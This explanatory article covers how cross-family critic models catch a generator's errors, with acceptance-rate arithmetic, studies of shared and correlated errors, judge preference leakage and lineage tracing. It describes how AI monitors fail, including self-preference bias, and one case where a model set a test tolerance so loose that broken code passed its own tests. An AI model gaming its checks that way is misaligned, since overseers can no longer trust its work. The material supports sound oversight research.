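# Whether a critic from a different model family reduces shared errors, and how to measure the gain

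## How a critic's value depends on the errors it shares with the generator

Large language models often make mistakes that look like correct work, and a common way to catch them is to have a second model check the first. The model that produces the answer, code or text is the generator, which research papers also call the solver. The model that judges this output as right or wrong, or lists its faults, is the critic, also called the verifier or judge. A critic helps only when it detects an error the generator missed. If both models make the same mistake on the same question, the critic accepts the error.

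For this reason, many developers choose a critic from a different model family, meaning the models that one developer releases under one name, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Alibaba's Qwen3. Researchers don't all define families the same way. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, counts a base model and its post-trained version (the same weights after further training to follow instructions and reason) as two families. A family label therefore may not match a model's training lineage, which consists of its starting weights, its training data and any teacher models whose outputs it learned from. For example, two models with different names may have learned from the same teacher.

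There are three ways to pair a generator with a critic. In self-checking, the generator judges its own output, usually in a fresh context. In same-family checking, the critic is another model from the generator's family, and in cross-family checking, the critic is a model from a different family.

In April 2026 GitHub added a critic named Rubber Duck to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant. When a user picks one of Anthropic's Claude models to plan and write the code, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviews the work. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent sends its plan, code or tests to the critic, which reads them alongside the rest of the codebase and returns a list of issues sorted by severity. The critic cannot edit files, and the main agent decides what to do with the list. In one test the critic found a loop that overwrote the same dictionary key on every pass,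 silently dropping three of four categories from every search. GitHub (2026) later added the reverse arrangement, with Claude reviewing the work of a GPT model. Microsoft offers a similar pairing for research reports, in which GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it.

A lot of checking uses a critic from the generator's own family. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese trade-press summary of Anthropic's account, reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that Claude agents also review it. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by over 40%. The team also relies on automated tests, human approval for riskier changes and staged releases, so these figures don't measure how many errors the Claude reviewers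 missed, but they do show that a team can use same-family checking at a large scale without an obvious collapse in quality.

GitHub argues for using a critic from a different model family because a model reviewing its own work has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". The general claim is that a model from a different family makes different errors and therefore catches more, and each part of that claim needs its own evidence. GitHub tested the product on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems from real software projects, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. On problems that span three or more files and would normally take over 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. But the comparison did not include a Claude critic, so the gain could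 come from the change of family, from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer, or from having any second look.

### What a critic adds

Some arithmetic helps to pull these explanations apart. Let *a* be the generator's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *t* be the critic's true acceptance rate, the share of the right outputs that it passes, and let *f* be its false acceptance rate, the share of the wrong outputs that it passes. Right outputs that get through make up *at* of the total, and wrong outputs that get through make up (1 − *a*)*f*. The share of accepted outputs that are right is therefore

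accepted accuracy = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. A critic with *t* = 0.90 passes 720 of the right answers. If *f* = 0.60, it also passes 120 of the wrong ones, so 720 of the 840 accepted answers are right, or 85.7%. People switch to a critic from a different family in the hope that it will share fewer of the generator's errors. If the switch lowers *f* to 0.40 and nothing else changes, the critic passes only 80 wrong answers, and accuracy among accepted answers rises to 90.0%.

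In practice, changing the family usually changes other things too. The available model from another developer may be a weaker judge, with, say, *t* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.45. It passes 560 right answers and 90 wrong ones, for an accepted accuracy of 86.2%. That is slightly better than the original critic's 85.7%, but the new critic rejects 240 right answers.

| Critic | *t* | *f* | Accepted answers that are right | Right answers it rejects | All answers it rejects |
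|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, shares many errors | 0.90 | 0.60 | 85.7% | 10% | 16% |
| Able, shares fewer errors | 0.90 | 0.40 | 90.0% | 10% | 20% |
| Weaker, from another family | 0.70 | 0.45 | 86.2% | 30% | 35% |

The same formula is easier to use in odds form. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a theoretical preprint with synthetic tests, measures a critic's evidence by the ratio *t*/*f*. The generator's odds of being right are *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 4 to 1 here, and acceptance by the critic multiplies them by *t*/*f*. The three critics in the table multiply the odds by 1.5, 2.25 and about 1.56. A critic with *t* equal to *f* leaves the odds unchanged, however many answers it rejects, because it rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. A critic that passes only 70% of right answers would need an *f* of about 0.31 to match the 90.0% in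 the middle row.

The harm from rejecting right answers depends on what happens after a rejection. If the generator tries again until the critic accepts, it needs about 1.2 attempts per accepted answer with either able critic and 1.5 with the weaker one, assuming that every attempt is a fresh draw from the same mix. Lu and colleagues assume this retry setting in their measure of a critic's usefulness, verifier gain, which is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the generator's own accuracy. If a person has to check every rejected answer instead, they check 350 of every 1,000 answers with the weaker critic and 200 with the critic in the middle row. Without retries or human review, the rejected right answers are lost.

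Published error rates suggest that the invented numbers above are plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, reports a language-model critic with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on the MATH-500 problem set. Read as rates, these give *f* = 0.336 and *t* = 0.838, which would raise the generator's accuracy from 80% to about 91% among accepted answers. The review also describes AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised maths reward model that passes just 2.0% of wrong answers but turns down 39.2% of right ones. Under the formula, its accepted accuracy is above 99%, but it loses more correct answers than the language-model critic does.

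The AceMath figure, however, comes from a test whose wrong answers were synthetic corruptions of correct ones. Han argues that *f* is only meaningful when the test uses the generator's own errors, since a critic can be excellent on errors in general and still miss the kinds its generator tends to produce. Planted mistakes may be much easier to detect than those a model makes on its own. A critic's *f* therefore depends on the generator as well as the critic, and a figure published for one generator may not apply to another.

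### Competence can outweigh the change of family

The formula has no term for family, so family matters only if it changes *t* or *f*. Both also depend on the critic's ability and the kind of error the generator makes. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how much these two factors matter in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. Their generators were Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and their critics came from OpenAI, so all these pairs were cross-family. Each critic saw the problem and the worked solution but not the reference answer.

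In the first experiment, the critic was always the small model gpt-4o-mini, and the generator varied. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the critic accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest generator (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter one. The second experiment used harder competition problems and a single 7-billion-parameter generator, and the critic varied. Here gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, and the stronger gpt-4.1 accepted about 5%. These are single runs with fairly wide error margins (the 55% could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 66%), but the differences are too large for noise to explain. Knowing only that a critic comes from a different family is therefore a very loose guide to its false acceptance rate *f*, which ranged from about 0.05 to 0.55 in these experiments.

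The strong critic had a drawback too, because it rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong. Those figures imply that it rejected roughly 15% of the right answers and that about 96% of the answers it accepted were right. That would be acceptable for many purposes, but it did not suit Rajput and colleagues. Their system sends every rejected answer to an expensive model, and they wanted to avoid paying for that model on nearly half of all questions.

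A better generator is harder to check because its errors are subtler. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which crossed 15 generators with 15 critics, found that weak generators tend to produce surface errors such as self-contradictions, which a critic can spot without much understanding of the problem. Strong generators carry an early error, such as a missed case, coherently through to the end, so the result reads like a correct solution. Rajput and colleagues distinguish these subtle errors from shared ones. Any fixed critic, related to the generator or not, has trouble catching a subtle error, whereas a shared error gets through because the same wrong reasoning looks right to both models. Both kinds of error raise *f*, and a single measurement of *f* cannot separate them.

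In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of proofs and other open-ended mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged their own responses and each other's. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judge of the three, could not identify the errors in the stronger models' work, even though those models come from other developers. GPT-5 caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's responses than in its own. These results refute the simple rule that a critic from another model family always finds a generator's mistakes better than the generator does. Shared training may still hide errors, though, since Gemini's mistakes may just have been subtler than GPT-5's.

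### How shared errors enter the false acceptance rate

The link between shared errors and *f* is clearest for a critic that never reads the generator's reasoning. It solves the problem itself, compares the two final answers, and accepts if they match. Assume that each question has one right answer. When the generator is wrong, such a critic can pass the output only if it is wrong too and has landed on the same wrong answer. So

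*f* = P(critic wrong, given generator wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given both wrong)

The first factor measures how often the two models miss the same questions, and the second measures how often they then give the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the second factor is always 1 and every joint failure becomes a false acceptance. On a question with a numerical answer, the two models may often both be wrong but disagree, and the critic then rejects the wrong output even though it doesn't know the right one.

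Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the second factor on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions offer ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers, so pairing two of the best models may not give independent errors.

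Kim and colleagues also tested the comparison-style critic directly, using a judge model's answers as the key to score other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had given the same ones. This inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, since it marked their correct answers as wrong when it had failed to reach them itself.

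As this last effect shows, such a critic's *t* and *f* are linked through its own accuracy. Take again a generator that is right on 80% of questions, and a critic that is also right on 80%. Suppose the critic is wrong on half of the questions the generator misses, and that the two choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on Helm. Then *f* = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The critic's other errors fall on questions the generator gets right, so *t* = 0.875 and accepted accuracy is 92.1%.

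If the two models' failures are instead independent and the critic's accuracy stays at 80%, the critic misses only 20% of the questions that the generator misses, so *f* drops to 0.12. Because its overall accuracy hasn't changed, more of its mistakes now fall on questions the generator got right, so *t* also drops, to 0.80. Accepted accuracy rises to 96.4%, so independence is well worth having here, but the more independent critic rejects more correct work even though it is equally skilled.

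Suppose a less able critic solves only 60% of the questions, but its failures are fully independent of the generator's. Then *t* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.24, and accepted accuracy is 90.9%. That is below the 92.1% of the abler critic with heavily overlapping errors, and the less able critic rejects 40% of the right answers instead of 12.5%. How much critic accuracy one should give up for independence depends on the actual numbers, including the 60% agreement on wrong answers, which may change from pair to pair.

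### When the critic reads the solution

Most critics in use, including Rubber Duck, read the generator's work rather than solving the task from scratch. For these critics, the product of the two probabilities is a reference point that no longer gives *f* exactly, and *f* can be higher or lower.

A reading critic does better when checking is easier than solving. Lu and colleagues give the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution takes a long search but checking a finished grid takes a quick pass over rows, columns and boxes. A critic that couldn't solve the puzzle can still notice two sevens in one row. Checking a matrix product by redoing the multiplication, however, is as hard as computing it in the first place. Factual recall is the worst case, because a critic can't check who signed a treaty without knowing who signed it. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that checking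 produced larger gains on mathematical and logical tasks than on knowledge questions.

Reading finished work also gives the critic a narrower job than the generator had, and sometimes new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026), which concerns long tasks carried out by agents, lists reasons why even the same model can improve on its own output. Comparing several attempts at one task exposes disagreements that no single attempt contains. A critic can spend all its effort on one doubtful claim. It can make checks that the generator skipped, such as looking up a source or redoing a calculation, and it can follow a checklist drawn from earlier failures. None of this requires a critic from a different model family. If a cross-family critic has tools and a checklist that the self-check it replaces lacked, any improvement may come from those additions rather than from the change of family.

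The solution itself can also mislead a critic. A critic that judges text may accept an empty response, which a critic that solved the problem independently would reject because there would be no answer to match. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock reasoning openers raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 14.6% for GPT-4o. A critic can have this weakness for surface form whether or not it shares any of the generator's mistakes about the subject.

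Hiding the proposed answer and asking the critic to solve the problem afresh may not remove shared errors if the critic is the same model as the generator. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. When the models read and judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and had the same model solve the question again, it made the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. Hiding the answer removed the influence of the text, but the model still misread the image. When the generator and critic are identical, the product in the formula is close to its maximum.

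A more specific check worked better. When an accepted answer differed from the model's fresh attempt, Jin and colleagues reduced the disagreement to a small visual question, which the same model answered without seeing either candidate. Across their tests, this caught 23.9% of the false acceptances but wrongly revoked 12.1% of the true ones. So it is possible to lower *f* without changing the model, although *t* falls here too.

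Sometimes the evidence that the critic relies on is faulty. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulation code, describes a program by GPT-5.6 Luna that passed the model's own tests but failed all six benchmark checks. The model had set the error tolerance in its test larger than the movement the program was meant to compute, so an answer of zero would have passed. A critic from another developer would have no reason to reject the program if it saw only that the tests passed. To find the error, it would have to read the tests or write new ones.

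One therefore cannot calculate a reading critic's false acceptance rate from the two models' answer records. Those records show how much room there is for shared errors, but measuring the rate requires showing the critic the generator's actual mistakes.

### Three questions to keep apart

Claims about cross-family checking often run together three questions that need different data.

To measure whether two models err together, one needs only their answers to the same questions and an answer key. Kim and colleagues have data of this kind. High overlap in their errors is a warning, but it does not by itself show how a critic will behave when it reads the generator's work.

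To test whether a critic accepts more of its own family's errors, several critics have to judge the same wrong outputs from several generators. Otherwise, a high acceptance rate might mean that a critic is lenient or that a generator's errors are subtle. Jin and colleagues used this design to study self-checking. After allowing for both factors, they found that the odds of a critic accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. This is strong evidence that models are more likely to accept their own errors in one medical domain, but it doesn't show that the effect extends to sibling models in the same family.

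A buyer cares whether changing the critic's family improves the final result at equal cost, and testing this requires a same-family alternative with the same budget. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports a similar comparison. With $3 to spend per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in a benchmark of 219 code changes, against 61.3% for the best arrangement that used only one of the models. Because the budgets were equal, this is more informative than a test with and without a critic. But it compares panels of reviewers, not a generator paired with different critics. The gain of about five points came from combining two models, so the result doesn't show whether replacing a single same-family critic with one from another family would do as well.

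## Choosing models with different training, not only different names

GitHub's argument for a critic from another developer depends on the two models having been trained differently. But companies collect text from the same web, start from each other's published weights and train on each other's outputs, and any of these can give two models the same mistake. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families and found that some pairs from different developers failed together more often than question difficulty would explain. Their data can't show why, because a shared error looks the same whether it came from a common corpus, a common teacher model or similar training methods. Anyone choosing a critic therefore has to consider which of the possible causes an outsider can check.

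### Where shared errors come from

Large models first learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, so a false claim that many sites repeat can reach many models. Outsiders can assume some overlap in training data but can rarely measure it, since developers seldom publish everything they used. Kuai and colleagues note that existing tests can find some benchmark questions that leaked into training data, but they are weak at detecting paraphrased ones and don't show whether two models are independent.

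Shared base weights are easier to establish. A company can download another company's open model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and release it under its own brand. The new model starts with what the base model learned, including its mistakes. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base models. Adversarial prompts tuned to attack a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models did. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, lets developers name the base model on a model card, but the entry is optional and nobody verifies it. If the weights of both models are public, an outsider can compare them directly. Otherwise the evidence has to come from the models' outputs.

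Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can pass errors from one company's model to another's even when the teacher's weights are secret, because a developer only needs to send the teacher questions and save its replies. Outsiders can sometimes detect distillation, but the methods work much better on open models than on closed ones.

Two developers' models can also share a teacher without either developer copying the other, if both were trained on the same synthetic instruction data (example questions with model-written answers). One student model may draw on several others. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a coding model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and a larger Qwen model, using prompts written by OpenAI's o3-mini. If developers name their datasets,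 an outsider can check whether both models' documentation lists the same one. Otherwise, the outsider has to trace each model's teachers separately and see whether the lists overlap. Nobody yet knows what tracing would find when one model has rewritten another's answers before training, and the paper leaves that question open.

Preference training is even harder to trace. A developer adjusts a model towards the answers that a rater, a person or another model, marks as better. Developers who use the same rater model, or give their raters similar instructions, may reward the same bad habits. Documentation sometimes names the rater model. Rawat and colleagues tested their tracing method only on student models that had learned from a teacher's full answers, so it doesn't address preference training.

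Finally, models may agree on a wrong answer because a common reference source is wrong. An outsider can check this by comparing their answer with primary evidence, without knowing how the models were trained. The answer key is worth checking too. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions, and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was right. These cases were exceptional, but they would make two models' errors look more alike than they are.

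### How judges treat models that learned from them

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of how shared training data affects a judge. The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The students were Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, in versions without instruction training so that an earlier teacher would be less likely to affect the results. Two copies of the same student then answered the same questions, and both of their teachers judged which answer was better.

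One test compared two copies of Mistral, one that had learned from GPT-4o and one that had learned from Gemini. The copy that learned from GPT-4o won 55.1% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge but only 36.8% when Gemini was, so each judge picked the copy that had learned from it as the overall winner.

Li and colleagues calculate a preference leakage score from such results. For each student, let *w* be its win rate when its own teacher judges, and *m* the average of its win rates under the two judges. The student's relative gain is (*w* − *m*)/*m*, and the score is the average of the two students' gains. In the contest above, GPT-4o's student has *m* = 45.95% and a gain of 19.9%, while Gemini's student has *m* = 54.05% and a gain of 16.9%, so the score is 18.4%.

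The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral student models and pairs of judges from OpenAI and Google. They ran the contests on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
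| A model fine-tuned on the judge's outputs, answering the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's outputs, answering new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same developer | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a fine-tuned Mistral wrote the data, so a buyer going by names would see no connection with OpenAI or Google. Yet the judges' bias was almost as strong as when they had written the data themselves. In the last row the developer was the same, and the bias nearly vanished. A rule based on developers' names would therefore have allowed the judges in the second and third rows and excluded those in the last. These figures come from one small student model and one pair of developers, and the judges in the last row were older models (GPT-3.5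 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro), so age or ability may explain part of the drop.

Even when a judge had written the data itself, the score depended heavily on the pair of judges. With Qwen students, it averaged 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini but only 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Mistral students, it averaged −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero means that the two judges largely agreed about who won. They could agree because neither was biased or because both favored the same features, in which case switching from one to the other would gain little. Human ratings of 100 questions suggested that Gemini was the most biased of the three judges and Llama the least.

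The bias also depends on how the student learns from the teacher. When students learned only from the teachers' choices between two answers, as in preference training, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When they only saw four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, it was −2.7%. Mixing the synthetic data with other data lowered the bias roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared. A critic may therefore still be somewhat biased toward a model that got only a small part of its training data from that critic.

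The judges' bias apparently did not depend on recognising their students, since they did no better than guessing when asked to pick out their own student's answers. However, a small text classifier had 82.4% accuracy in identifying which of the three teachers a student had learned from. Much of the bias seems to come from style and formatting. Rewriting the answers to remove the teacher's style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

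These results have a weakness for choosing a critic, because they measure which answer a judge prefers, not whether it passes a wrong one. The bias was smallest on mathematical questions, where an answer is more clearly right or wrong, and larger on programming and writing. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring judging errors by using pairs of answers that people had already ranked, where some answers came from models related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. The share of cases in which the judge wrongly favoured the related model was 17.8 points higher than the share in which it wrongly favoured the other. Warning the judge to be impartial did not help (18.3), but correcting its choices by its measured bias on similar examples reduced the difference to 7.3. These errors are disagreements with human preference, so the figures still don't give a false acceptance rate.

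### Tracing teachers and relatives

Since hidden teachers can matter this much, it would help to identify them from a model's outputs. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on the outputs of five open teachers and tried to match each student to its teacher. Matching by text similarity did barely better than chance. Choosing the teacher that assigned the highest probability to the student's text didn't work either. Gemma, for example, assigned a low probability to summaries by its own student.

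Sentence structure was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced words with their parts of speech, collected common four-part patterns (such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb) and trained a simple classifier on them. It identified the correct teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that students keep traces of their teachers, but the classifier is not accurate enough for a buyer to rely on when checking a single model. The method also assumes that the true teacher is among the candidates.

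Rawat and colleagues get much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They take a candidate teacher's answers and calculate how probable each answer is under the finished student and under the earlier checkpoint, a saved version from before the suspected distillation. The score for each answer is

score = loss under the earlier checkpoint − loss under the student

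where loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower loss means a more predictable text. A teacher whose answers became much more predictable than the other candidates' answers is the likely source. Subtracting the earlier loss matters because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict.

In tests on 19 student models that the researchers had trained, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for each of seven publicly released models that had learned from it. The signal appeared after only 32 training examples. But when the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. This is a serious obstacle to using the method on closed reasoning models, whose providers often hide or summarise the reasoning.

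Deciding whether a model had any teacher is harder than picking the most likely one from a list. A stricter test flagged only 13 of the 19 students, including one of the seven that Llama 3.3 70B had taught. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and set the threshold without examples from that teacher, the test picked a wrong teacher in five of 19 cases. So a negative result is weak evidence that a model had no teacher, and a positive result can be wrong.

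Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models with undisclosed teachers. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and it ranked OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model near the top for DeepSeek-R1. The results are preliminary, according to Rawat and colleagues, but if they are right, models from three developers are linked in one chain of teachers and students.

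Other researchers have tried to reconstruct whole family trees of models. Bradley built an early one using only the models' errors. For each pair among his 37 models, he took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same option. Every pair matched more often than they would have by choosing among the wrong options at random. The median pair was 13.15 standard deviations above chance. Grouping the models by these scores put Anthropic's models together and most Llama models together.

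However, the scores exaggerate how closely models are related, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and unrelated models may choose the same one. The tree also changed with the clustering method. Llama 3 70B Instruct made errors unlike those of every other model, including its own base model. This result is still useful for choosing a critic because it shows that models with a shared base don't always share errors.

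Most other methods compare more of the models' output than just their wrong answers. *PhyloLM* (2024) builds a tree by comparing the tokens that models generate after the same contexts, and recovers the known families of open models. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds its tree from a numerical summary of each model's behaviour and generally recovers the known order of development, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3, without using release dates. Both trees group models by similar behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of descent.

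Ogawa and colleagues try to work out which models descend from which. Fine-tuning a model makes its training examples more probable, and later descendants keep some of that increase, so the order of descent can be inferred from the pattern of increases. On 25 small family trees of models that they built themselves, their method found the right parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples, compared with about 17% or less by chance. The method requires token probabilities, the original base model and a full list of the fine-tuning tasks. An auditor might have these, but a customer comparing commercial critics usually won't.

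### A procedure for choosing the critic

Together with the documentation, these tools can rule out some poor choices before any expensive testing, but they cannot prove that two models are independent. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. For the generator and each candidate critic, record the developer, the base weights, what the developer discloses about training data, and any known teachers or rater models. If someone made the model by merging the weights of several others, list all of them.
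2. Mark each entry as documented, inferred from a tracing test, or unknown. A blank on a model card is an unknown, not evidence that there was no teacher.
3. Treat a distilled model as a relative of both its base and its teacher, and treat two models with the same teacher as relatives of each other. The developer's name still counts for something, since Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models from the same developer.
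4. Run the remaining candidates on a sample of the task with known answers, and shortlist those of similar competence. Keep the best critic from the generator's own family on the list for comparison.
5. Show every shortlisted critic the same real outputs from the generator, right and wrong, and measure its true and false acceptance rates.

Suppose a team uses a Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematical problems and wants a critic from another family. DeepSeek made one candidate, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A team that looks only at the developer would still count it as cross-family.

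| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepSeek | Documented |
| Base weights | Qwen, from Alibaba | Documented |
| Pretraining data | Mainly what Alibaba used for the base | Largely unknown |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1 | Documented, and confirmed by tracing |
| The teacher's own teachers | Possibly o1 or an earlier QwQ model | Inferred, tentative |

The candidate shares base weights with the generator's family, so it counts as a relative under step 3. It would also be a relative of a DeepSeek generator, through its teacher, and of any other model that learned from DeepSeek-R1. Both relationships matter because distillation doesn't necessarily replace what the base model had learned. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers a way to trace the steps of a single answer by comparing each step's probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled model.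 It sorts the steps into those from the teacher, those from the original student, those common to both and those that distillation strengthened. If a mistaken step comes from the original student, here a Qwen model, a Qwen generator may well make the same mistake.

Judging by training history alone, a Llama or Gemma model with no known Qwen or DeepSeek teacher would be a better candidate. If it is a much weaker judge, though, the distilled model may still be the better critic, so the team should test both on the same solutions. The distilled model's training history is a reason to suspect shared errors, but its extra training may have removed many of them.

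Public information about how closed models were trained is incomplete. For the Claude and GPT models paired in GitHub's Copilot, the developers are known, but public documents don't settle how far the training data overlap or whether both models learned from some of the same synthetic text. The best tracing method needs token probabilities from the student and a suitable earlier checkpoint, which outsiders generally can't get for these models. *PhyloLM* places GPT, Claude and Gemini models on its trees, but nobody outside the companies has the true lineage to check them against. Most of the training record is therefore unknown for such a pair, and the choice of critic has to rest on how often each candidate fails to flag the generator's actual errors.

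## Measuring how far two models make the same errors

Outsiders know little about how developers trained the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but anyone with an answer key can give two models the same questions and compare their mistakes. Expressing the overlap as a number is harder, because the common measures give different values for the same data, and some go up simply because both models are accurate.

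### Five measures on one set of answers

Suppose a generator and a critic answer the same 100 questions, each with four options and one right answer. Each model gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 12 questions, and on 9 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator right | 72 | 8 |
| Generator wrong | 8 | 12 (9 with the same wrong option) |

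If their errors were independent, the two models would both fail on 0.20 × 0.20 × 100 = 4 questions. They both fail on 12, three times as many.

Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the error rates of the generator and the critic (both 0.20), and let *k* be the number of answer options. Let *R* be the share of questions that both get right (0.72), *J* the share that both get wrong (0.12), and *S* the share on which both give the same wrong answer (0.09). Error consistency and CAPA both have the form (*c* − *c*₀)/(1 − *c*₀), where *c* is the observed agreement and *c*₀ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies.

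| Measure | Formula | Value here | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | *R* + *S* | 0.81 | How much agreement accuracy alone produces |
| Agreement when both are wrong | *S*/*J* | 0.09/0.12 = 0.75 | How often the models fail together |
| Phi | (*J* − *e*₁*e*₂)/√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)) | 0.08/0.16 = 0.50 | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Error consistency | *c* = *R* + *J*; *c*₀ = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂ | (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.50 | Whether the wrong answers match |
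| CAPA, using each model's chosen option | *c* = *R* + *S*; *c*₀ = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂/(*k* − 1) | (0.81 − 0.653)/0.347 = 0.45 | That some wrong options are more tempting than others |

None of the five allows for some questions being hard for every model.

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. It doesn't require an answer key, but it is a poor measure of shared errors. Two models that are each right on 95% of questions and never miss the same question still agree on 90%. Raw agreement is mainly useful for spotting models that are near-copies of each other.

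Agreement when both models are wrong is the second factor in the earlier formula for a critic that solves each question itself and compares answers. It can mislead on its own, because two models that are both wrong on only one question in a thousand score 1.0 if they happen to choose the same wrong option. A buyer also needs the first factor, which is the share of the generator's errors that the critic misses too. That share is *J*/*e*₁, or 0.60 here, so this critic would have a false acceptance rate of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

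Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two models' right-or-wrong records. It is 0 if they fail together as often as independent models would, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people, starts with the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. It then subtracts the share expected from independent models, because that share depends on accuracy. It is 82% if both models are 90% accurate, but only 50% if both are 50% accurate. For equally accurate models, phi and error consistency are equal.

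When two models have unequal accuracies, phi and error consistency can suggest moderate overlap even if the critic misses every question the generator misses. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the generator misses 20 and the critic misses 40, including all of those 20. Phi is then 0.61 and error consistency is 0.55. Both measures treat the two models symmetrically, but a critic's usefulness depends on *J*/*e*₁, the share of the generator's errors that the critic also makes, which is 1.0 here. Anyone choosing a critic should therefore report that share next to phi.

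Phi and error consistency would also stay at 0.50 if the models in the table chose different wrong options on all 12 joint failures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) partly to correct this. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and its chance correction assumes that when two independent models are both wrong, they pick the same one of three wrong options a third of the time. With 12 joint failures, CAPA ranges from 0.19 if the wrong options never match to 0.54 if they always do. Its value of 0.45 in the table equals the false acceptance rate only by coincidence.

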